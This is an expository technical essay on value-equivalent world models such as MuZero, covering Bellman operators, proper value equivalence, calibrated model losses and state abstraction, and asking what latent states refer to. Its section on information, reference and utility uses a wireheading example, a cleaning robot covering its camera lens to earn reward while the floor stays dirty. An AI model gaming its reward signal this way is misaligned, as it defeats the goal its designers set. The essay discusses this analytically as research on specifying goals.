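# Value-equivalent world models and what their latent states refer to

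## World models, reward and the question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a video game or a room with a robot in it, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Some agents learn only which actions lead to high total reward. Others also learn a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions, and use it to compare courses of action before taking one.

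World models differ in what their designers train them to predict. Many predict the agent's future observations, such as the next frame of a video. A smaller family, of which the game-playing agent MuZero is the best known, predicts only what bears directly on choosing an action: the immediate reward, the reward still to come, and the action itself. Both kinds summarise the current situation in a vector of numbers called the latent state. MuZero's training objective has no term that penalises the latent state for leaving out what the agent observed.

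It is then unclear what such a vector refers to, if anything. The answer matters to anyone who wants to give an agent a goal other than reward. A designer might write a function of the latent state that is high when the floor is clean, and have the agent maximise it. Whether this could work depends on how the latent state relates to the actual floor.

### Reward, value and the Bellman operator

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define an MDP by a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a reward function $r$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and the probability that state $s'$ comes next is $p(s'|s,a)$. "Markov"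 means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for acting. For each state it gives a probability to each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow when the agent starts there and acts by that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s\,\bigr]$$

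Here $R_k$ is the reward for the action the agent takes $k$ steps after the start, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over everything that might happen when $\pi$ picks the actions. Value depends on both the state and the policy. For example, the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one.

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. It keeps the infinite sum finite and favours short routes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

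Computing a value by adding up endless futures is impractical. The Bellman operator gets there one step at a time. It takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, however wrong, and returns a new one:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\bigl(r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr)$$

The new number for a state is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted old number for the state that follows.

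In a toy environment from *Reinforcement Learning*, three squares form a column with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and it receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom exit and 0 otherwise. If the policy is always to move down, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the initial guess is 0 for every square, the first application of the operator raises the lowest square's value to 1 and leaves the other two at 0. The second raises the middle square's value to 0.9, and the third raises the top square's to 0.81. Further applications change nothing, because these are the true values under this policy. In larger environments the estimates may only approach their limit, but Grimm and colleagues note that the limit is always $v_\pi$, whatever the initial guess.

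The operator depends on the environment only through the reward and the average of $v$ over the next states. An agent that does not know $r$ and $p$ can learn approximations from experience and use those instead, which is the simplest form of model-based reinforcement learning.

An MDP assumes that the agent observes the state itself, which it seldom does outside board games. A robot whose camera shows a door, for example, can't tell from the image alone which of the building's many similar doors it is seeing. The agent has to combine its current observation with its past observations and actions into an internal latent state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing this latent state with the environment's state, because the agent constructs the latent state from its history and the two need not correspond one to one.

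### The parts of a world model

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists four components: an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward predictor and an optional decoder. MuZero and similar agents add a fifth, a value head that works from the same latent state.

- The encoder turns observations into a latent state, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$. The compression can be severe. Zidan and colleagues cite a system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber whose encoder reduced frames of 64 by 64 pixels to vectors of 32 numbers.
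- The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. They can run on their own output, so a single observation is enough to start an imagined sequence of any length.
- The reward head predicts the immediate reward from a latent state and an action.
- The value head predicts the value of the situation that a latent state summarises.
- The decoder turns a latent state back into an observation. It can supply an error signal for training, and it lets people look at what the model predicts.

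Planning with these parts goes roughly as follows. The encoder runs once on the history so far. For each candidate sequence of $H$ actions, the latent dynamics produce a chain of imagined latent states, and the heads score it:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^H\, \hat v(z_{t+H})$$

The first term adds up the predicted rewards, and the second estimates the rewards after the last imagined step. The agent takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence, receives a new observation and plans again. Real systems use more sophisticated searches, but they all compare action sequences using latent states. After the encoder has run, the agent uses no observations until it has acted, and it doesn't need the decoder, if there is one.

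### Training with observations and without them

A network learns through small changes to its parameters that reduce an error, so the choice of error determines which facts the latent state can't lose without increasing that error.

Reconstruction is one choice. The designers add a decoder and penalise the difference between its output and the real observation. EMERALD, the model in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), has this penalty among its training terms:

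$$L_{rec} = \lVert \hat o_t - o_t \rVert_2^2$$

This is the squared difference between the decoded image $\hat o_t$ and the real image $o_t$, summed over the pixels. Besides reconstructing the image, EMERALD learns to predict reward and whether the episode continues. Suppose a kitchen robot uses such a model and is rewarded for washing dishes. Wall tiles fill much of the camera image, so a latent state that omits their colour produces a large reconstruction error, even though the colour is irrelevant to washing dishes.

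MuZero has no decoder and is trained only to predict reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) write in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that its internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Under this kind of training, the kitchen robot's model can lose the tile colour without increasing its training loss.

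Training allows the encoder to discard tile colour but does not force it to, so the encoder may keep facts that no target requires. How much the targets require varies with the task. In Go, the reward is the result of the game, which can depend on a single stone anywhere on the board, so a model that predicts it well must encode much of the position. If a robot's reward depends on one switch, its model needs to encode very little of the room.

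Another target is the latent state itself. In self-prediction, the latent dynamics learn to match the encoder's output at later steps. This alone does not guarantee that the latent state contains any information about the environment. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that returns the same constant for every history, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless for any decision. Designers therefore combine self-prediction with other targets or with methods that prevent this collapse.

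Zhu proposes control sufficiency as the test of a good latent state, meaning that an agent using only the latent state can achieve as much reward as one using the full history. A latent state can meet this test and still omit any fact about the environment that doesn't affect reward.

### Information, reference and utility

Wireheading means obtaining high reward or utility by altering the signal that measures it, without achieving the intended goal. For example, a cleaning robot that receives high reward whenever its camera registers no dirt can wirehead by covering the lens, which maximizes its reward but leaves the floor dirty.

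Better prediction does not remove the problem, because the reward head learns from the rewards that the agent received. An accurate reward head therefore predicts high reward for the covered lens too. Someone who hopes to use the latent state to direct the robot at the floor has to ask three questions about that state, which people often confuse.

One question is whether facts about the environment, such as where the dirt is, can be recovered from the latent state. Researchers can test this by training a second network to predict such a fact from the latent state, without changing the world model. *WoMAP* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a system that finds objects from verbal descriptions. The system's decoder turns latent states into images for people to inspect, and the decoder's errors do not alter the rest of the model. This separation matters because, if those errors reached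 the encoder, training the decoder could itself put the information into the latent state.

Another question is whether the latent state refers to the dirt, as a dot on a map refers to a town. Whatever refers to something can be wrong about it, as a map is when it puts the town on the wrong bank of the river. If a latent state refers to dirt, then some latent states must be mistakes about dirt, and something must make them mistakes. A network that predicts dirt from the latent state with 95 per cent accuracy does not provide this, since the other 5 per cent may be the network's mistakes rather than the latent state's.

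The last question is about utility. Suppose an agent chooses its actions to maximise a model-based utility function, that is, some function $U(z)$ of the latent state. Would it pursue something in the world, or only predicted reward? An agent "pursues" an outcome here only in the sense that its choices reliably bring that outcome about when circumstances change. An agent that pursues clean floors and one that pursues high predicted reward may behave identically while the lens is clear, but they behave differently once covering the lens becomes an option.

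The answers can differ widely. Suppose the owner of an umbrella stall records only each day's takings. Takings go up on wet days, so anyone who compares the book with old weather records can learn to infer the weather from it and usually be right. The book carries information about rain, but its entries stand for money. If a coach party buys forty umbrellas on a dry day, the high figure is a correct record of the takings, not a mistake about the weather. Nor does the information about rain give someone who tries to raise the figures a reason to want rain. They might move the stall to a busier street or write down larger numbers.

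Reference also differs from utility. The entries in a ledger stand for money, but a person who maximises them by writing larger numbers gains no money.

A latent state trained on reward and value could be like the book. We could recover facts about the environment from it because those facts correlate with reward, just as rain correlates with takings. But an entry in the book is a single number that isn't used to predict anything, whereas a latent state feeds dynamics that predict what different actions would do. That extra structure might justify saying that the state is about more than reward.

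If the encoder produces the same latent state $z$ for a clean floor and a covered lens, then $z$ has no information that distinguishes them. $U(z)$ is therefore the same for both, and no choice of $U$ can rank the clean floor higher.

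## How MuZero learns latent states, and the definition of value equivalence

An encoder's training determines whether it maps two situations to the same latent state. MuZero's encoder is trained together with the rest of the model, on games that MuZero plays. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched using a perfect simulator of each board game, which computed the position after a move, listed the legal moves and recognised the end of a game. MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, played Go slightly better, and outscored R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

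### Choosing a move

The model consists of three networks: the encoder $\phi$, a dynamics network $g$ and a prediction network $f$. The dynamics network returns a predicted reward along with the next latent state, so it includes the reward head. The prediction network returns a value and a policy. Writing $z^k$ for the latent state after $k$ imagined actions:

$$z^0 = \phi(h_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k)$$

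In Atari, the history $h_t$ consists of the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. In Go it is the last eight board positions.

MuZero chooses an action by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures in many short passes. Each pass starts at $z^0$ and follows actions already in the tree. It favours actions with high average returns so far, and those that $f$ rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. When the pass reaches an action outside the tree, $g$ computes one new latent state and $f$ estimates its value. The search then updates the averages along the path. The more passes an action receives, the more likely MuZero is to play it. MuZero makes 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

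The search checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree it may try illegal moves, although the network soon learns to give them low probability. It may also continue after the game has ended. Training treats the end of a game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value. The search can use a latent state three moves after checkmate like any other, even though that state corresponds to no chess position.

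### One training step

MuZero stores each game it plays, including the observations, actions, rewards and search results. A training step starts from a moment $t$ in a stored game. The encoder runs once, on the history up to $t$. The dynamics network then runs $K = 5$ times, once for each of the next five actions the agent took. The model receives none of the later observations. At each step, training compares the model's predictions with targets from the stored game.

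- The reward target is the reward $u$ that the agent received at that step.
- The value target adds up the next $n$ received rewards and then uses the search's own estimate $\nu$ for everything after them:

$$G_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

- The policy target $\pi_t$ is the share of search passes that each action received. If 600 of 800 passes began with one move, the target for that move is 0.75.

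For example, if $n = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$, the next two rewards are 0 and 1, and the search then estimates a value of 5, the value target is $0 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.95$. MuZero uses $n = 10$ in Atari. In board games, the value target is the final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The total loss adds up the errors over all steps:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Bigl[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k)\Bigr] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

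Here $\ell^r$, $\ell^v$ and $\ell^p$ measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of all three networks. The last term penalises large parameters. Board games have no reward before the end, so MuZero omits the reward term for them. All three networks learn from the same total loss. An error in the reward predicted for step five therefore changes both the dynamics network and the encoder, whose output five steps earlier had to contain the information needed to predict that reward.

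Much of the training signal comes from the model itself. The policy target and the last term of the Atari value target both come from a search that runs on the model. Only the observed rewards and game results are independent of the model. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored 0, compared with 4,753 for human testers. An agent that never receives a reward has a reward target of 0 at every step, and a model can match that target even if it gives every screen the same latent state.

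### What the loss leaves open

Schrittwieser and colleagues note that nothing in this loss ties the latent state to the observation or to the environment's true state. They write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

The latent state is large enough to hold more than the targets require. In Go it has 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, more than enough to encode the whole position. In Atari it has 9,216 numbers, about one per cent as many as the 32 input frames contain, so some compression is unavoidable.

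The loss also never compares the dynamics network's output with the encoder's. When the agent considers advancing a pawn, the dynamics network computes a latent state for the resulting position. If the agent makes the move, the encoder computes another from the new board. These two vectors can be completely different as long as they lead to the same predictions. A self-prediction term would penalise the difference, but MuZero has none. This is a problem for defining a utility on the latent state. A function fitted to the encoder's output might identify the pawn correctly there but give meaningless results on the dynamics network's latent states, which planning depends on.

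The stored games contain only the actions that the agent took, but the search also has to evaluate other actions. If the agent never takes an action in a given situation, no term in the loss directly measures the error in the model's prediction for it, so any accuracy there comes from generalisation.

MuZero's playing strength suggests that this works well in some games. In Go, its play kept improving as search time increased from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, and it matched AlphaZero's search with a perfect simulator. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at about 100 passes. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests this may be because the model was less accurate. MuZero also played Atari games well with a single pass, where the policy network alone picks the action, so high Atari scores are weak evidence that the dynamics network is accurate.

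Two forerunners of MuZero appeared in 2017. The Predictron, by David Silver and colleagues, learned an abstract model that predicted value but had no actions. Value Prediction Networks, by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, added actions and planned by lookahead, but did not predict a policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues say such models share value equivalence, meaning that from the same real starting state, the total reward along an imagined path matches the total along the real one.

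### The definition of value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues gave value equivalence a formal definition in 2020. In their definition, a model is a pair $m = (r, p)$ of rewards and transition probabilities, and the environment itself is one such model. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Write $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ for the Bellman operator of one model, $m$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for that of another, $\tilde m$. Value equivalence for the chosen sets means that every update comes out the same in both:

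$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Suppose an environment has three rooms, A, B and C, and a function $v$ assigns them 0, 1 and 2. One action leads to A or C with equal probability, so the average of $v$ afterwards is 1. In a wrong model, the same action always leads to B, so the average is also 1. If the rewards agree too, no test that uses only $v$ can distinguish the model from the environment. A second function, $w$, assigns the rooms 0, 1 and 4. Its average after the action is 2 in the environment and 1 in the model, so the two are no longer equivalent when $w$ is included.

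Adding policies to $\Pi$ or functions to $\mathcal{V}$ can only shrink the set of models that are equivalent to the environment. If the true model is among the candidates, it always stays in the set, and it is the only one left when $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contain every policy and every function. This is because applying the Bellman operator to a function that is 0 everywhere gives the expected reward, and once the reward is known, applying it to a function that is 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere gives the probability of reaching that state. Policies that always take the same action give these quantities for each action separately.

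Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set shrinks when the reward is known and the numbers of states and actions are finite. For each state, a model has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ unknown probabilities, one for each combination of action and next state. Each pair of a policy and a function supplies one equation about them. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, all independent of each other, there are $mk$ equations per state, so the set of equivalent models has dimension at most

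$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\bigl(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\bigr)$$

The dimension is the number of quantities in the model that can still vary freely. Suppose the three rooms have two actions, and $\Pi$ contains the two policies that always take one of them, so that $m = 2$. The bound is then $3 \times (6 - 2k)$:

| Functions ($k$) | Bound on the dimension | Actual dimension, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
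| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is loose because it doesn't account for probabilities summing to 1. The last column does, for functions such as $v$ and $w$ above. Those two functions are enough to determine all 18 probabilities. In general, the bound reaches zero when $m = |\mathcal{A}|$ and $k = |\mathcal{S}|$, so determining the whole environment takes about as many independent functions as there are states.

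Grimm and colleagues see the size of the set as an advantage, because a network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the true model but able to represent an equivalent one. They compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood, the standard method, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible. They used two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, with data from an agent that acted at random. Policies learned from the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, and the gap was largest when the models were most severely restricted.

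They also conjecture that MuZero is an approximate case of their principle, in which the policies are the action sequences from the stored games and the functions are the components of MuZero's value and policy predictions. They suggest that the variety of these policies and functions explains why MuZero outperformed its predecessors.

The definition of value equivalence assumes that the two models being compared share a given set of states, which limits what it implies about latent states. But MuZero has to learn its latent states at the same time as its dynamics. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence also favours particular ways of representing states.

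### Proper value equivalence

A planner ultimately needs the values of policies, not the result of a single Bellman update on an arbitrary function. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore consider models that agree with the environment after $k$ updates in a row. As $k$ grows without limit, repeated updates turn every starting function into the policy's value function, and the condition becomes

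$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

A model that meets it is a proper value-equivalent model. There is no longer any set $\mathcal{V}$ to choose.

This condition is much weaker, and many models can meet it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, because it tests each policy only on that policy's own value function. The model's Bellman operator has to leave $v_\pi$ unchanged, but its effect on other functions doesn't matter.

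A loop of two states is enough to show this. There is only one action, and therefore only one policy. The action leads from state A to state B with a reward of 1, and from B back to A with a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value of A is $4/3$ and the value of B is $2/3$. A model in which A leads to itself with a reward of $2/3$, and B leads to itself with a reward of $1/3$, gives the same values. This model gets every transition and every reward wrong, but it is still a proper value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues use longer loops of this kind in their proofs.

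MuZero's loss would penalise this model for predicting a reward of $2/3$ where the agent received 1. In this respect, MuZero's targets are stricter than proper value equivalence.

Other errors concern facts that don't affect value. Suppose each state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Grimm and colleagues construct a model in which $x$ changes as it does in the environment, while $y$ is reset to a fixed setting $y_0$ at every step. Each choice of $y_0$ gives a model with the correct values, and so would any other behaviour of $y$. For the kitchen robot, $x$ might describe the dishes and $y$ the time on a wall clock. A model in which the clock always shows noon predicts the right values, and so does one in which it always shows three.

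A fact that is irrelevant to the reward can still constrain the model if some policy in $\Pi$ responds to it. Suppose $\Pi$ includes the policy of washing dishes only at even hours. The value of that policy depends on the clock, and a model whose clock always shows noon gets that value wrong because in that model the robot never stops washing. If $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, very little counts as superfluous.

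These models are good enough for planning, however wrong they are in other respects. If every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, the policies rank in the same order in both, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that $\Pi$ only needs to contain all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, for this guarantee to hold. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy.

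In one of their experiments, they trained a model of Four Rooms, a maze of four connected rooms, to give all policies their correct values, then traced the optimal policy's path in the model. The path contained many diagonal steps, which the maze does not allow, but the errors in the model's transitions cancelled out in the values. The imagined path did not correctly predict where the agent would go, even though the policy was optimal.

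The guarantee of optimality holds only for the reward that defines the values. If a designer replaced that reward with a preference about which squares the agent crosses, a model with diagonal steps could give the wrong answer.

### MuZero's loss as a bound

Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero's training approximately enforces proper value equivalence. They analyse a variant of its loss with squared errors and no policy term:

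$$\ell^{\mu}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Bigl[\bigl(G_{t+k} - \hat v(z^k)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(u_{t+k} - \hat r(z^k)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Let $\pi$ be the behaviour policy, which is the policy that the agent followed when it collected the games. They show that for some constant $C > 0$,

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell^{\mu}_t\bigr] \;\geq\; \bigl\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^{K}_\pi v_\pi \bigr\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side measures how much the true value function changes after $K$ updates with the learned model. It is zero if the model gives $\pi$ its true value, so a small loss guarantees a small error.

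The proof relates both sides to the gaps between expected predictions and expected targets for the current value estimate, the value $K$ steps ahead and the rewards on the way. The loss is at least as large as the squared gaps, because an average of squared errors is at least as large as the square of the average error. The error on the right is no larger than a weighted sum of these gaps. The argument also assumes that the largest error in the value estimates is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation leaves out many details of MuZero and approximates others.

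This result covers only a single policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. A model can value the behaviour policy correctly and still be wrong about every action that policy avoids, and a planner looks for improvements among those actions. To cover more policies, Grimm and colleagues stored earlier versions of the agent's policy and value function and added a loss term for them. This raised the median score on the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

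The bound is also of little use when the loss can't get close to zero. In an environment with random outcomes, even perfect expected predictions leave an error, because individual returns vary around their average. The proof discards this variation, but the training loss includes it, so a change to the model may lower the total loss by reducing variation while making the average prediction worse.

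### Random outcomes and uncalibrated losses

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this can happen. They study a family of losses that includes MuZero's value loss and the loss of IterVAML, a method Amir-massoud Farahmand published in 2018. IterVAML's loss compares the value of the state the model predicts with the estimated value of the state the environment reached, while MuZero's compares the predicted state's value with received rewards plus a later value estimate.

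They call a loss calibrated if minimising it always minimises the error that it stands in for. Both losses turn out to be uncalibrated when the model is stochastic, meaning that it samples its next state at random. With a sample from the model and a sample from the environment, the expected loss for a single step has three parts:

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{env}}[v]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_{\text{model}}(v) + \operatorname{Var}_{\text{env}}(v)$$

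The first term is the error that training should remove. The middle term penalizes the model for predicting varied outcomes, even if the outcomes really vary. The last term does not depend on the model.

Suppose an action leads to a state of value 0 with probability $1/4$ and to a state of value 2 with probability $3/4$, and consider two models that can predict only these states:

| Model | Average value | Expected loss | Model's variance | Loss minus variance |
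|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always the better state | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong model has the lower loss, so training would choose it and overestimate the value of the action. More data would not help.

The last column shows the correction that Voelcker and colleagues propose. They sample several next states from the model, estimate the variance of those states' values and subtract it from the loss. The correct model then has the lower loss again, and they prove that the corrected version of IterVAML's loss is calibrated. The method works because a program can sample its own model as often as needed, whereas the environment usually provides only one outcome for each action.

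The correction does not fix how MuZero trains the value head. MuZero uses the same error to adjust both the model and the value estimates. In the earlier example, with a perfect stochastic model, training compares the value of the imagined state with the return from the real state, but the two states are drawn separately. The average target is 1.5 whichever state the model generates, so the error is smallest when the value head assigns 1.5 to both the good outcome and the bad one.

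*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) had already proved that this bias occurs in environments with random transitions. It affects the later terms of MuZero's loss but not the $k = 0$ term, because that term compares a real state with the return that followed it. The 2025 paper recommends training the model with the corrected loss and training the value head separately on the states themselves.

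The 2023 paper also tested the losses on a simulated humanoid that learns to run, with random noise added to its actions. With little noise, all agents kept their performance. With strong noise, the agent with MuZero's loss fell to the level of a baseline that used self-prediction without a value-based model loss, while the agent with IterVAML's loss did better. The difference is hard to attribute to the proven bias alone, because the proof concerns a perfect stochastic model, whereas the experiments followed a design that normally has deterministic dynamics. Both agents also used self-prediction, which has its own bias in random environments.

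### What deterministic models can still achieve

MuZero's own dynamics network is deterministic, meaning that the same latent state and action always give the same next latent state. Its predictions therefore have no variance for the loss to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues accordingly list both losses as calibrated for deterministic models, even in stochastic environments. They write in their abstract that the losses are uncalibrated "as normally used", which is too broad, since they also note that most implementations use deterministic models.

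A deterministic model can be adequate for a random environment, as the three rooms show. An action that leads to A or C with equal probability has the same average value as one that always leads to B. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model that matches the average value in this way exists under certain conditions, which include continuous transitions, a continuous value function and a state space without gaps. Under these conditions, the value function takes every number between any two of its values, so some latent state always has exactly the average value of the possible outcomes.

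That latent state need not represent any of those outcomes. In the example, the agent never ends up in B. If the model predicts that the agent will be in B, the predicted value is correct but the location is wrong. A utility function that depends on which room the agent is in would therefore give the wrong result for this action.

The proof covers one step and one value function. Matching one function does not guarantee matching another. In the earlier example, B has the right average for $v$ but the wrong one for $w$. MuZero's latent states have to support predictions of reward, value and policy over several steps. The proof does not show that a deterministic model can always do this, or that training would find one that does.

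A deterministic model trained by self-prediction learns to predict the average of the possible next latent states. The value of that average state is guaranteed to equal the average of the states' values only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant. Otherwise, the latent-state and value targets push the model towards different predictions.

The experimental results are mixed. Voelcker and colleagues first used small, randomly generated environments, where the corrected IterVAML loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was deterministic. They then trained agents on seven tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. On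 the humanoid tasks, deterministic models and IterVAML's loss gave the best results.

The existence proof also assumes that the encoder is one-to-one, meaning that no two environment states share a latent state. It therefore does not apply to an encoder that merges states.

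## What a reward-predictive latent state may merge, and which utilities it can then express

An encoder merges two states of the environment when it gives them the same latent state. Merging saves capacity and lets the agent apply what it learned in one state to the other, but it discards whatever distinguishes them. How much an encoder can merge without harm depends on what the latent state has to predict.

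*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals for merging states into five kinds, from strict to loose, according to what merged states must have in common. The strictest is bisimulation.

### What merged states must share

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, use the standard definition of bisimulation. Divide the states of an environment into groups. The division is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

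$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} p(s'|s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} p(s'|s_2,a)$$

A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that any two states in the same group give the same reward for each action and lead to each group with the same probability, though not necessarily to the same states. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. Gelada and colleagues give an example from the Atari game *Asteroids*, in which the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play, so two screens that differ only in those colours can share a group.

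A looser requirement concerns rewards alone. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call a latent state reward-predictive if it is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. For every $t$ there must be a function $g_t$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t \,\big|\, s, a_1, \dots, a_t\bigr] = g_t\bigl(\phi(s), a_1, \dots, a_t\bigr)$$

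The main example is a grid of three rows and three columns, where entering the right-hand column earns a reward of 1. An encoder that keeps only the column reduces the nine states to three. From the left-hand column, the actions right, down, right produce the rewards 0, 0, 1 in both the full grid and the reduced one, where "down" leaves the latent state unchanged.

In another of their examples, merging two states fails. Three states form a chain with a single action, which leads from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to itself. Only the last transition earns a reward, here taken to be 1. An encoder might merge the first two states because both give an immediate reward of 0. But taking the action a second time earns 0 if the chain started in the first state and 1 if it started in the second. A merged model fitted to equal numbers of visits predicts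 a second reward of 0.5 for both.

In a deterministic environment, two states with the same rewards for every action sequence are also bisimilar. If the agent takes the same action in both, the next two states must also have matching rewards for every action sequence, so grouping states this way gives a bisimulation. This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose one corridor leads to a room with a prize of 1 behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability, and the agent can see which once inside. Another corridor leads to a room with a prize of 0.5 behind each door. Any fixed sequence of actions has the same expected rewards from both corridors, but an agent that looks before choosing a door gets 1 from the first corridor and 0.5 from the second.

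Lehnert and Littman's theorems exclude this case with stronger assumptions. Each latent state is a separate label, and the latent dynamics must give the correct reward and the correct probability of every next label. Merged states are then bisimilar. Lehnert and Littman prove the same result for an encoder trained with successor features, which are discounted sums of the latent states the agent can expect to visit. If the predictions are exact for one policy that depends only on the latent state, they are exact for all such policies.

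An even looser condition requires merged states to agree only on value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing afterwards has the same value as one that gives 0 now and 1 a step later. A latent state can merge the two if it only has to predict value, but not if it has to predict each reward. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) places proper value-equivalent models at this level. MuZero's loss for Atari is stricter, because it also compares individual rewards.

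Agreement on the value of every policy can only cover policies that act the same way in merged states. This excludes a policy like washing dishes only at even hours if states at even and odd hours are merged.

An encoder can merge even more if only the values of the best policy matter. Suppose one door leads to a room where the left-hand switch gives a reward of 1 and the right-hand switch gives 0, and another door leads to a room where both switches give 1. Opening either door is equally good for an agent that then acts optimally, but the second door is better for an agent that always presses the right-hand switch.

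Of the five kinds that Li and colleagues list, the fourth preserves the best action and its value, and the fifth preserves only the best action. The table below also includes reward sequences, which are not in their list and come from Lehnert and Littman's definition.

| What merged states must share | A difference that merging may discard | Is the best policy for the merged model also best in the environment? |
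|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | The colour of an asteroid | Yes |
| Expected rewards for every action sequence | Whether looking before choosing helps | Guaranteed if the environment is deterministic |
| Values of every policy | Whether a reward comes now or, suitably larger, later | Yes |
| Optimal value of every action | What happens after a later mistake | Yes |
| Best action and its value | How costly the other actions are | Yes |
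| Best action only | How good the state is | Not always |

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, use a small grid world to show how a looser requirement lets an abstraction merge more states. The agent has a position, plus a colour and a counter with $d$ possible settings each. One action raises the counter at a fixed cost, and another changes the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action can drop the counter, but must keep the colour and both coordinates of the position. If it only has to preserve the best action and its value, it can also drop the colour, because changing the colour is never the best action. If it only has to preserve the best action, the horizontal coordinate is enough.

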